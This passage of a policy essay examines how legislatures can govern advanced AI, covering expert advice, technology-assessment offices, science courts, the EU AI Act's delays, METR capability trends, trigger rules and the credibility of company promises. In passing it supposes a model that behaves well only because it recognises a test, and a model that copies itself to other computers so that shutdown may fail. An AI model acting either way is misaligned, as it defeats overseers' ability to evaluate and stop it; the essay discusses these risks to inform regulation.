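Dahl largely accepted the second premise and attacked the third. Nuclear strategists have to decide whether to risk a war to deter one, which targets they may attack, and whether surrender could ever be better than fighting on. Knowing how missiles work doesn't answer those questions. Dahl thought specialist training might even dull people's moral sense, and that strategists often avoided such questions because they found them disturbing.

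Questions that look technical can also depend on people's attitudes to risk. Dahl imagined two strategies. The first would probably prevent nuclear war, but if war came, it would kill nearly all Americans. The second would make war more likely, but the war would kill about a quarter of them. Suppose the chance of war is 5% under the first strategy and 20% under the second, so that the expected number of deaths is about the same. An expert might be able to estimate the two percentages, but expertise can't show whether a small chance of losing everyone is better than a larger chance of losing a quarter.

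Experts don't reason about such choices more consistently than other people, either. Dahl cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people about a disease that would kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the researchers reworded the same options, most people switched, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

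Dahl thought that experts, even in their own fields, often fail to understand why the real world doesn't follow their rules, and he included the people who planned nuclear weapons. The Pentagon put several warheads, each with its own target, on a single missile. The Soviet Union did the same, which made arms control harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to single warheads. Many critics had predicted this using little more than common sense.

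As for virtue, Dahl agreed with Lord Acton that power tends to corrupt, and with John Stuart Mill that people's interests are safe only when they can defend those interests themselves. He added that nobody had found a satisfactory way to choose guardians or to remove those who turned out badly.

A supporter of guardianship can accept some of this and still argue that experts who are only as good as voters at moral judgement, but know more about the technology, should make better decisions overall. In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko (2024) goes further, arguing that some people inevitably have more of the virtues and skills needed to govern, which makes it doubtful that universal suffrage is morally justified.

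Dahl's argument depends heavily on whether guardians would serve the public, and on what happens if they don't. A legislature can take back a decision it has delegated, but Dahl pointed out that people who hand power to guardians can recover it only by revolution. A mistake about the guardians' motives could therefore be permanent. Voters make mistakes too, but Dahl thought they could learn from them.

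Johnson's proposal was closer to delegation, because Congress could still regulate the companies next year. It would become a surrender of authority if the companies meanwhile built something that no later Congress could control.

The guardians might also be AI systems, as Lazar and Pascal fear. Dahl thought no human discipline combined all the knowledge that governing requires. He suggested testing anyone who claimed otherwise by asking them for policies in a dozen fields and having specialists in each field judge the answers. A frontier model might do well on that test. But researchers have no reliable way to verify that a model is pursuing the public good, and people who had surrendered control to it might be unable even to revolt.

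Dahl admitted that the United States already had something close to guardianship in nuclear policy. In 1953, he had written that atomic energy seemed to present choices that "defy wide popular understanding and control", according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016). In his 1985 book, quoted in the British magazine Prospect (2026), he says that Americans had "turned over to a small group of people decisions of incalculable importance". He was not sure how, if at all, they could recapture a control they had never had. His argument shows why guardianship is dangerous, but it doesn't show that ordinary democratic institutions can control such decisions.

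### Experts as advisers

In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann suggested a more modest role for experts. He called it an "unworkable fiction" that everybody must form a competent opinion on all public affairs, and argued that representative government needs an independent organisation of experts to explain the facts to those who decide. The philosopher John Dewey reviewed Lippmann's books favourably but had more hope for the public, which he thought could overcome its ignorance if it became a real community. Later scholars turned this into a famous debate between an elitist and a democrat. Michael Schudson (2008) points out in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat* that Lippmann never replied to Dewey and never proposed that experts should rule. Lippmann wanted them to inform officials without caring what the officials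 decided, and thought that everyone, including experts, was an outsider on most subjects. Schudson agrees that Lippmann had too much faith in experts, but thinks they more often fail democracy by keeping quiet in front of powerful people than by bullying them.

In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2012) sets out in more detail how experts could advise without ruling. He argues that citizens remain in charge of a society as long as they choose its aims, meaning both their values and the trade-offs between them. Parties offer voters different packages of aims, legislators bargain over them, and experts help work out the means. People learn about their values and interests in everyday life, he argues, but few have time to study economics or engineering after a day's work.

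This arrangement fails if the experts pursue aims of their own, or if politicians ignore them. Christiano describes four mechanisms that can prevent this:

- **Solidarity.** People trust experts who share their aims, such as an economist who belongs to their party or trade union.
- **Overlapping understanding.** An economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to a legislator, who explains it to voters. Each knows enough of the previous person's subject to notice some mistakes.
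- **Competition.** Rival parties have their own experts, who gain by exposing the other side's errors.
- **Sanctions.** Experts who make obvious mistakes lose their reputations, and politicians stop consulting them.

If these mechanisms work, experts filter out policies that contradict what nearly all of them believe, and politicians can choose among the rest. A senator doesn't have to understand the statistics behind a theory, as long as a substantial number of specialists who do think the theory is respectable.

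### How much risk to accept

Decisions about AGI are hard to divide between aims and means. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. A lenient test would block 90 of the dangerous models, but also 180 of the 900 safe ones. A strict test would block 99 of the dangerous models and 450 of the safe ones. The strict test would therefore block nine more dangerous models but also 270 more safe ones, or 30 safe models for each additional dangerous one.

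Experts can estimate that ratio. But some of the safe models might help to cure diseases, and one of the dangerous models might help somebody start a pandemic. Whether to give up 30 safe models to stop one dangerous one is a trade-off between values, so in Christiano's scheme the citizens decide. A legislature that told an agency only to "choose a good test" would have delegated that decision without noticing.

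Now suppose the citizens do decide, and would give up as many as 100 safe models to stop one dangerous one. They should choose the strict test. But other experts think only 10 of the 1,000 models are dangerous. If these experts are right, the strict test blocks about 330 more safe models for each extra dangerous one it stops, and the citizens should choose the lenient test. The policy they should choose therefore depends on which experts they believe, even when their values stay the same.

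AI researchers disagree by at least that much. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. More than a third put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher, while others put it close to zero. Respectable experts hold almost every view on this risk, so Christiano's filter would exclude very little.

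Christiano recognises the problem. He thinks a layperson can't justify siding with a majority of experts unless nearly all of them agree. When they don't, he thinks policymakers may act on any theory with substantial support, even if their choice is somewhat arbitrary. This is tolerable for the minimum wage, one of his examples, because a government that picks the wrong theory can change the law after a few years, but it is less tolerable if the wrong choice leads to an irreversible disaster.

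A legislature could decide in advance how to act when experts disagree. It might tell a regulator to use the more worrying estimates for irreversible steps, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, and the average estimate for everything else. That rule is itself a choice about aims, so Christiano's division of labour can apply to AGI, but citizens or their representatives have to decide how cautious to be under uncertainty as well as what they want.

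The experts' estimates may also reflect their feelings about the technology. Dahl quotes John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Kemeny said he met distinguished scientists whose beliefs bordered on religion, and who described as certain what they knew were only small possibilities. Someone who has spent a career building AI, or warning about it, could easily do the same.

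### Who employs the experts

Christiano warns that when one group pays for most of the expertise, it is likely to reflect that group's interests. He thinks the danger is greater where researchers rely on guesswork and intuition. Forecasts about AGI involve plenty of both, and much of the relevant expertise sits inside the companies that a government would regulate.

Prospect compares this with the financial crisis of 2008, when few legislators, regulators or bank directors understood the derivatives that crashed the economy, and the people who did understand them worked for the banks. Even insiders understand AI less than one might hope. Amodei wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". But a company can know far more than a senator about what its models did in testing, even if it can't explain why they did it.

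This weakens all four of Christiano's mechanisms. Voters can't easily find a frontier researcher who works for their trade union. Overlapping understanding depends on independent scientists who can check what companies tell officials. But Lieu pointed out that outside researchers, and even the Pentagon, can use the most advanced systems only if developers let them. He called this a long-term risk to national security and scientific progress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*. A company's reputation also doesn't suffer from mistakes that outsiders never hear about.

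Competition works somewhat better. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed different rules for testing, and each has a reason to point out flaws in the other's plan. But both make their money from AI, so competition between them is unlikely to produce a strong case against building AGI.

*The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) identifies a further objection to relying on experts. Even people who set aside their own interests may work in organisations that lead to bad decisions. For example, a researcher at an AI company might honestly report that a model is dangerous, and a manager might keep the report from legislators. The remedy is to change who controls the information, since hiring more honest researchers wouldn't help.

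The views of company experts still deserve some weight. They have given some of the most prominent warnings about AI, and several chief executives asked for limits that could cost them money. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, thinks their warnings deserve attention but objects to letting them write the rules. Common Dreams quotes her as saying that lawmakers should listen to "independent experts, researchers, civil society, and the communities most impacted".

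On CNN and NBC, Johnson proposed starting with a meeting between Trump, members of Congress and the people who run the companies. After a meeting with Trump, cabinet members and industry leaders, he told the press at the White House on 29 September that he expected it to "go down as one of the most historic" gatherings (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). Legislators can learn from such a meeting what the companies think, but they need another source to find out whether it is true.

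### Giving elected bodies knowledge of their own

Congress used to have such a source in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies for its committees. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office. Its staff wrote the reports, with advice from panels that usually included industry, academics and critics of the technology. The reports generally set out several policies and their likely consequences without recommending one, which is close to what Lippmann and Christiano wanted from experts.

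The office published about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. It closed in 1995, after Republicans won control of both chambers and promised to cut Congress's own spending. OTA cost only about $22 million a year, but it was easy to cut because its work benefited Congress in general and few voters had heard of it. Critics said its studies took too long and duplicated other bodies' work. Some Republicans also thought it favoured Democrats, partly because it had doubted that Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan would work.

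That history suggests balanced membership won't protect an expert office if one party comes to dislike its findings. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. Since 2019 a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has done some similar work. OTA mostly gathered and assessed what other people knew, but for AGI, Congress would also need someone who could examine unreleased models.

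The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its technical specialists test frontier models, including some before release, and research better ways to test them. They can tell ministers what a model did in their own experiments, so the government doesn't have to rely entirely on a company's account. However, the institute depends on companies for access because no statute obliges them to provide it.

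The institute is also part of a government department and answers to ministers. MPs can question those ministers and read what the institute publishes, but they can't direct its work the way committees of Congress could ask OTA for a study. Parliament has its own Office of Science and Technology, which mainly writes short briefings for MPs and doesn't test models. So if ministers and MPs disagreed about a model's dangers, the ministers would have better information.

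The United Nations created a third kind of body in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from different parts of the world and serve in a personal capacity. They summarise research on the risks, opportunities and effects of non-military AI, but don't tell governments what to do. Their summaries could help countries with no frontier developers and few specialists. They could also show legislators where experts agree and disagree, which is hard to learn from a handful of witnesses. But the panel has no power to inspect companies, so it can't summarise results that they keep private. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, also voted against appointing the panel's members.

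These bodies could make it easier to see what experts disagree about, but they would not end the disagreement. If one group expects a disaster because of test results that another group has never seen, sharing the results might change some minds. If both groups have seen the same evidence and still disagree, legislators at least know that another briefing is unlikely to help.

### Science courts

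In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more combative way to deal with disagreement. In what became known as a science court, scientists on each side of a dispute would present evidence and cross-examine one another. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, so that they could follow the arguments without having taken a side. They would publish their view of the facts and leave the policy to elected officials.

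A presidential task force recommended testing the science court in 1976. Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, then suggested using one to address a dispute over a high-voltage power line across farmland. Many of the farmers didn't want to limit the hearing to the line's health effects. They also wanted to argue about whether anybody needed the line and why they should bear the burden. The hearing never took place. Kantrowitz's method requires people to agree on which questions are factual, and they may disagree about that as much as about anything else.

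The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revised the proposal in her 2021 book *Politics and Expertise*. She argues that scientists make value judgements when they choose what to study and how much evidence is enough, so a panel of scientists can't provide facts free of those judgements. In her version, experts still argue against one another, but a jury of ordinary citizens hears them and reaches a verdict on a policy. Cross-examination would help the jurors find the assumptions and uncertainties behind each expert's position.

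Kantrowitz's court would suit a question such as whether a certain model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Advocates could argue about the design of the tests, and judges could say what the results show. Pamuk's court would suit the question of whether a company should be allowed to release the model, since the answer depends on how much risk people are willing to bear. A legislature could use both, and let Pamuk's jury hear the findings of Kantrowitz's court.

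Either court would need the power to obtain evidence. In an ordinary lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Without a similar rule, an AI company could decide which test results the court saw, and the scientists opposing it would have little to cross-examine. A trial between two sides could also make them look equally credible when almost all the evidence favours one. This is less of a problem for the overall risk of AGI, where experts are divided, than for narrower questions where they mostly agree.

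### What legislators need to know

Legislators' ignorance of technology can be embarrassing. In 2018, Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could stay in business without charging its users, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." Prospect asked chatbots how many legislators had the expertise to challenge AI developers. ChatGPT named one of the 650 members of the House of Commons, and Claude named four members of Congress. Chatbots' answers are weak evidence, but a careful count would probably also find few.

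Democracy doesn't require many more legislators to be experts. AEI's *The Dilemmas of Democracy* quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called democracy "a form of collaboration of ignorant people and experts". Senator Hatch needed to know who paid Facebook, because that would have helped him see whose interests the company served. An assistant could have told him in a minute, and he didn't need to understand the company's algorithms.

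To make decisions about AI, a legislator needs to know what could go wrong, how likely different experts think it is, who pays those experts, and which steps would be irreversible. An intelligent person can learn these things from good advisers. It takes more specialised knowledge to judge whether a test would detect a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test, and a legislature can delegate that judgement. The table shows one way to divide some of the main decisions.

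| Subject | What the legislature should decide | What it can delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | How much danger the public should bear, and for what benefits | Estimating the danger and designing tests |
| Proof | Whether companies must show that a model is safe, or regulators that it is dangerous | Judging whether the evidence meets the standard |
| Information | What companies must disclose, and to whom | Inspecting models and internal records |
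| Shutdown | Whether companies must be able to turn a model off | Technical requirements and regular drills |

Lieu's example of turning off rogue AI fits this division. Anyone can understand why a company should be able to do it, but it takes an engineer to find out whether a shutdown still works when a model has copied itself to other people's computers.

Legislators also have to check on the people they delegate to. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, recommends that legislators employ their own experts, summon industry leaders, and question other specialists to test what those leaders say. A committee could ask a company's chief scientist which result would persuade the company not to release a model, and then ask an independent researcher whether the company's tests could produce that result. If the researcher says they couldn't,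 the members have learned of an important weakness in the tests without having to understand how the model works.

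## Whether lawmaking is too slow

Legislators who ask the right questions can still act too late. In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control" that governments face with almost any invention. Early on, a government can easily change the technology but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are plain, companies have invested in the technology and people have come to depend on it, so changing it is expensive and takes years. For example, a city in 1905 could have easily restricted cars, but hardly anyone there foresaw the smog and the suburbs. By 1965 everyone could see the smog, but restricting cars was much harder because much of the city lived in suburbs that depended on them.

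Waiting for evidence doesn't resolve the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become visible only as people use it on a large scale. The evidence therefore tends to appear as people are coming to depend on the technology.

Amodei used Collingridge's dilemma to explain Anthropic's record on regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help somebody make biological weapons, but couldn't say what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures, so that legislators could use the evidence later. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough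 for binding rules, and that governments were at least a year behind. Starting with disclosure was a reasonable answer to the first half of the dilemma, but it also gave the companies several years with few rules, in which they became much bigger and harder to restrain.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could reverse and to keep technologies flexible enough to correct after adoption, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A government could follow this advice by making sure its hospitals and tax offices can switch AI suppliers. The advice helps less with mistakes that are irreversible from the start.

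### A fast technology and a slow law

Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The best-known measurements of how fast AI is improving come from METR, which gives models tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's "time horizon" is how long a task takes those people when the model succeeds in half of its attempts. Time horizons had reached about an hour by March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

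The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on the subject, has moved at a different pace.

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for companies that provide general-purpose models |
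| August 2026 | The Commission can fine those companies; original date for most rules on high-risk systems |
| December 2027 | New date for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts |

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and legislators had to write most of the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Those rules began to apply a little over four years after the proposal. The high-risk rules will apply more than six and a half years after it, and about half of that time comes after the Act became law. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Decoder's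 *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* quotes the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, who thought the original deadline was practically impossible to meet.

The EU postponed the rules much faster than it had written them. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that legislators fast-tracked it. European institutions can evidently legislate in eight months when they face a deadline, though agreeing to postpone a duty is easier than agreeing on what it should be.

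The delay will also have effects after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly (systems used by public authorities are treated more strictly). A company that starts selling software for screening job applicants in the summer of 2027 may therefore avoid the rules for as long as it makes no significant change to the design. This is a small-scale example of Collingridge's dilemma, because the law will be hardest to apply to the systems that spread during the delay.

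In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo objects instead that the Act regulates too much and sets overly demanding requirements for high-risk systems, and that the EU gave itself more time without fixing this. If she is right, Europeans would have gained little from getting the same rules sooner.

### Five doublings

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed the bill today and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would double five times before most of the law's duties began, growing from 27 hours to about 860, or roughly five months of full-time work.

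The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a shorter estimate for the years since 2023 than for the whole period it covered.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 5.0 | 32-fold |
| 131 days (January 2026 estimate, since 2023) | 4.2 | 18-fold |
| 197 days (January 2026 estimate, whole period) | 2.8 | 7-fold |

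Even the slowest trend would leave legislators regulating models very different from the ones they had debated. But a 32-fold increase in the length of tasks doesn't make a model 32 times as dangerous or useful. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and its estimate covers those whose answers a computer can check. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

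AI agents do less well on ordinary work, which is messier than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far short of the 27 hours in METR's results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such figures that forecasts based on METR's trend badly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He has a good case about the current level of ability, but the rate of improvement is harder to dismiss. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, while in March they had succeeded at 23% of tasks half as long.

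Whether lawmaking is too slow also depends on which changes it has to keep up with. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, distinguishes progress in AI methods from the slower work of building applications and getting people to adopt them, and predicts that the largest economic and social effects will take decades. On that view, legislators have time to regulate hiring software or medical AI as they have regulated other products. They would have much less time to deal with a danger that arises inside a laboratory, before anyone has adopted the technology.

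This autumn, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI was developing there very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it would help competitors. Legislators trying to judge how much time Congress has therefore can't check that evidence.

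A legislature can also write duties that don't become obsolete as models improve. A requirement to report every serious accident within three days would apply equally to today's models and to much more capable ones, while a list of forbidden capabilities would probably need rewriting.

### Whether a legislature could write an AI's principles

Anthropic calls the principles that guide Claude a constitution. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that representative governments might eventually contribute to the constitution. "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow," he said, adding that this was a reason to be careful about AI regulation in general. Lovely quotes the exchange in Obsolete as further evidence that Amodei would bring governments in too late.

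Amodei's worry is understandable. If Congress had written Claude's principles in 2024 and one of them turned out to make the model behave badly, Anthropic might have had to wait years for permission to correct it. But Congress could settle only a few questions whose answers shouldn't change, such as whether an AI agent should help a president stay in office after losing an election. People generally make national constitutions hard to amend because they contain rules of this kind. Congress could leave the rest to the company, including how an agent should handle passwords, which may change every few months.

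The argument that lawmaking is too slow also rests on the assumption that legislatures must adapt to the pace of AI development, but about five companies, including Anthropic, determine that pace. Amodei has since asked for binding laws on testing and on the pace of development. Those laws would constrain what companies do with their models but wouldn't give legislators a part in choosing a model's values.

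### Laws passed in days

Legislatures can act fast when they are frightened. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and within a week the US Treasury had asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices plunged. President George W. Bush signed a revised version on 3 October, 18 days after the collapse. In March 2020 Congress passed about $2.2 trillion of relief two weeks after President Donald Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19, and no senator voted against it. The British Parliament passed its Coronavirus Act in six days.

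Legislatures don't have to take years to pass laws. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described warnings about AI meeting "political intransigence" in Washington, which suggests that Congress is slow on AI at least partly because some members don't want to act.

In both crises, though, the harm was already visible, and much of the response was spending through existing institutions. An AI emergency might need inspectors who know how to examine a frontier model, and Congress can't create that expertise in two weeks. Even a quick law would come too late if the emergency began with something irreversible. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the government should take inexpensive steps now so that it could slow AI development later. They suggest choosing steps it wouldn't much regret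 if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

### Laws that adjust themselves

A legislature can also pass one law and let an agency keep it up to date. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and can ground them. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, without a new law from Congress.

Agencies are slower when they write general rules, because consulting the public often takes more than a year. Courts can add to the delay. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency that stretches an old law to cover a new kind of AI may well lose in court. Congress would have to state clearly that the agency can change the thresholds and tests. Delegation sometimes only moves the delay elsewhere. The EU left the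 details of its high-risk rules to standards bodies, which finished late.

A trigger rule takes effect when something measurable happens. Suppose Congress required government approval for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. From a time horizon of 27 hours, models would reach that threshold in about seven months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in about a year if it doubles every 197 days. Congress could pass the law without deciding which forecast to believe, and sceptics could vote for it on the grounds that it would never apply.

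Choosing what to measure is difficult. In June, Amodei proposed compulsory testing for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A company knows how much it will use before training starts and can't easily disguise it, but as methods improve, companies can build equally capable models with less. A threshold based on capability would reflect the danger more directly, but it depends on good tests. METR said in January that its task set contained relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do, and a test that every model passes can't distinguish among them. A company that wanted to stay below a capability threshold would also have little reason to test its models thoroughly.

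Anthropic has proposed using the unemployment rate as a trigger for economic help. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes a plan that would introduce wage insurance and training subsidies at around 5% unemployment and widen unemployment insurance at around 10%. Government statisticians already publish the rate, so companies couldn't manipulate it. But it rises only after people lose their jobs. That delay is acceptable for a rule about benefits, but a rule triggered only after the harm has happened can't prevent a catastrophe.

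Any threshold that a legislature picks now will probably be wrong. Holden Karnofsky accepted that this was also true of early safety policies, in which companies promised precautions if their models reached certain capabilities. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compared such policies to a first version of a product, and suggested that critics should worry less about the policies' lack of rigour and more about how often companies revised them. Legislators could apply the same standard to laws by requiring a review every year.

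A sunset clause forces a review by making a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Lawfare, an American legal publication, criticises many state AI laws for having no sunset clauses and collecting too little data to show whether they work. For example, if a state requires a chatbot to keep reminding users that it is not human, users may learn to ignore the reminders, and without an expiry date the state may never find out.

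Sunset clauses are riskier for rules about catastrophic dangers. If a testing law expired after three years, 41 senators could block its renewal, even if most people wanted to keep it. Renewal can also be too easy. Congress set some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then kept extending the most disputed of them until 2020. It may be best to put sunset clauses on new powers for officials and require regular reviews of the duties on companies.

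### Slowing AI down

A country could slow down the technology instead of speeding up government. Amodei argued for this in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted common standards, talks with China and independent evaluators inside each company, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He considers halting development both infeasible and undesirable.

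In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
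- A new model would have to wait before helping to build its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The fourth principle, the most novel, addresses Amodei's fear of a loop in which each model quickly builds a better one without human involvement. He suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before each model contributes to the next, so that people can study it first. An agency could extend the wait. Ninety days is shorter than one of METR's doubling periods and much shorter than the time Congress normally needs to pass a law. The wait would therefore help evaluators and regulators keep up, but it would help legislators only if the agency kept extending it.

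A broader slowdown would help legislators more. If time horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, they would grow about sixfold during an 18-month delay rather than 32-fold. But Congress would have to pass a law quickly to impose the slowdown that would give it more time. Amodei tried to avoid this problem in September by asking companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, though he acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

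Some critics are more worried about AI than Amodei is, and they doubt that his principles would slow it enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports requiring risk assessments but expects that a company could follow the letter of the rule without changing its behavior. Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

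Slowing down also delays new medicines, and it may end the United States' lead in AI. American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The extra year or two that Amodei wants would use up that lead unless China also slowed down, by agreement or because it couldn't get enough chips. He supports export controls partly for this reason.

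### Who gains power when governments hurry

Fast procedures usually hand decisions to the executive. The US Treasury's first draft of the 2008 bank rescue law was three pages long and would have prevented courts from reviewing how the Treasury used the $700 billion. Congress rejected that, released the money in stages, appointed overseers and gave the programme an expiry date. Even so, within two weeks of the law passing, the Treasury had switched its plan from buying mortgage assets to buying shares in banks. In December, after a bill to lend money to carmakers failed in the Senate, the Bush administration lent them money from the same fund. Similarly, British ministers ordered the first lockdown in 2020 under an older public health law, and Parliament approved the regulations weeks later.

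These decisions may have been right, and voters could judge the governments that made them, but legislators had much less influence over them than over ordinary laws. Emergency powers over AI could be more tempting to misuse, because an official who can block a model within days can also favour a friendly company or punish a critical one, as a federal judge found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained after the November essay that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Amodei did address the danger in June, when he argued that the power to block models should be limited to four specific risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

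Congress could also speed up its own procedures. For trade agreements, it has often bound itself to vote yes or no by a deadline, with no amendments and no need for 60 votes in the Senate. It could treat AI emergencies the same way, letting an agency block a model at once but requiring both chambers to vote within, say, 60 days on whether the block should continue. Members could not amend the agency's decision, and 60 days might be too short to understand it. But they would have to take a public position before the next election, which they can avoid when the president decides alone.

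## What non-binding assurances can and cannot do

Until Congress passes a law, the public depends largely on what AI companies promise. A non-binding assurance is a public promise by one company, or an accord signed by several, that no court or regulator can enforce as such. A court can still sometimes punish a broken promise on other grounds, for example if it deceived customers.

A company that breaks a non-binding promise may lose customers, employees or the goodwill of officials, and Bovens would count damage to its reputation as a consequence. But a promise is useful to the public only if people have good reason to expect the company to keep it.

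### When a promise is credible

If a company cares only about money, its promise is credible when outsiders can detect a breach and breaking the promise would cost the company more than it would gain. Suppose a company would gain $200 million by skipping a test it had promised to run, and would lose $500 million in business if anyone found out. It will run the test only if the chance of discovery is above 40%. If the chance is 30%, the company will skip the test, because its expected loss is only $150 million.

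Competition makes this harder. Suppose two companies each promise to hold back new models until they have tested them properly. If both keep the promise, each earns $4 billion. If only one breaks it, that company takes its rival's customers and earns $5 billion, but the damage to its reputation costs it $2 billion. The rival earns nothing. If both break the promise, each earns $2 billion, and neither loses money from a damaged reputation because customers have nowhere better to go. The table shows one company's profit in billions of dollars.

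| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its promise | 4 | 0 |
| Company breaks its promise | 3 | 2 |

Each company does best by copying the other. Economists call this an assurance game, and it can end with both companies keeping their promises or both breaking them. A company will keep its promise only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

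If nobody could detect a breach, a company that broke its promise while the other honored its own would keep the full $5 billion, so both would break their promises. If outsiders had a 75% chance of detecting the breach, that company would earn $3.5 billion on average, and each company would need to be at least 80% sure that the other would keep its promise. Inspection therefore deters cheating and makes it easier for companies to trust one another.

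Trust is harder with five companies. If each is 90% likely to keep its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all four of a company's rivals do so is about 66%. If one breach is enough to spoil the arrangement, that is slightly too low for the company to do better by keeping its own promise. A law could solve the problem by guaranteeing a fine of more than $2 billion for any breach, because each company would then do better by keeping its promise whatever its rivals did.

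Companies can also gain from keeping promises. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and calls this a "Race to the Top". In the example, it would make keeping a promise more profitable, perhaps by enough that a company would keep it even if others didn't.

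### What companies did after 2023

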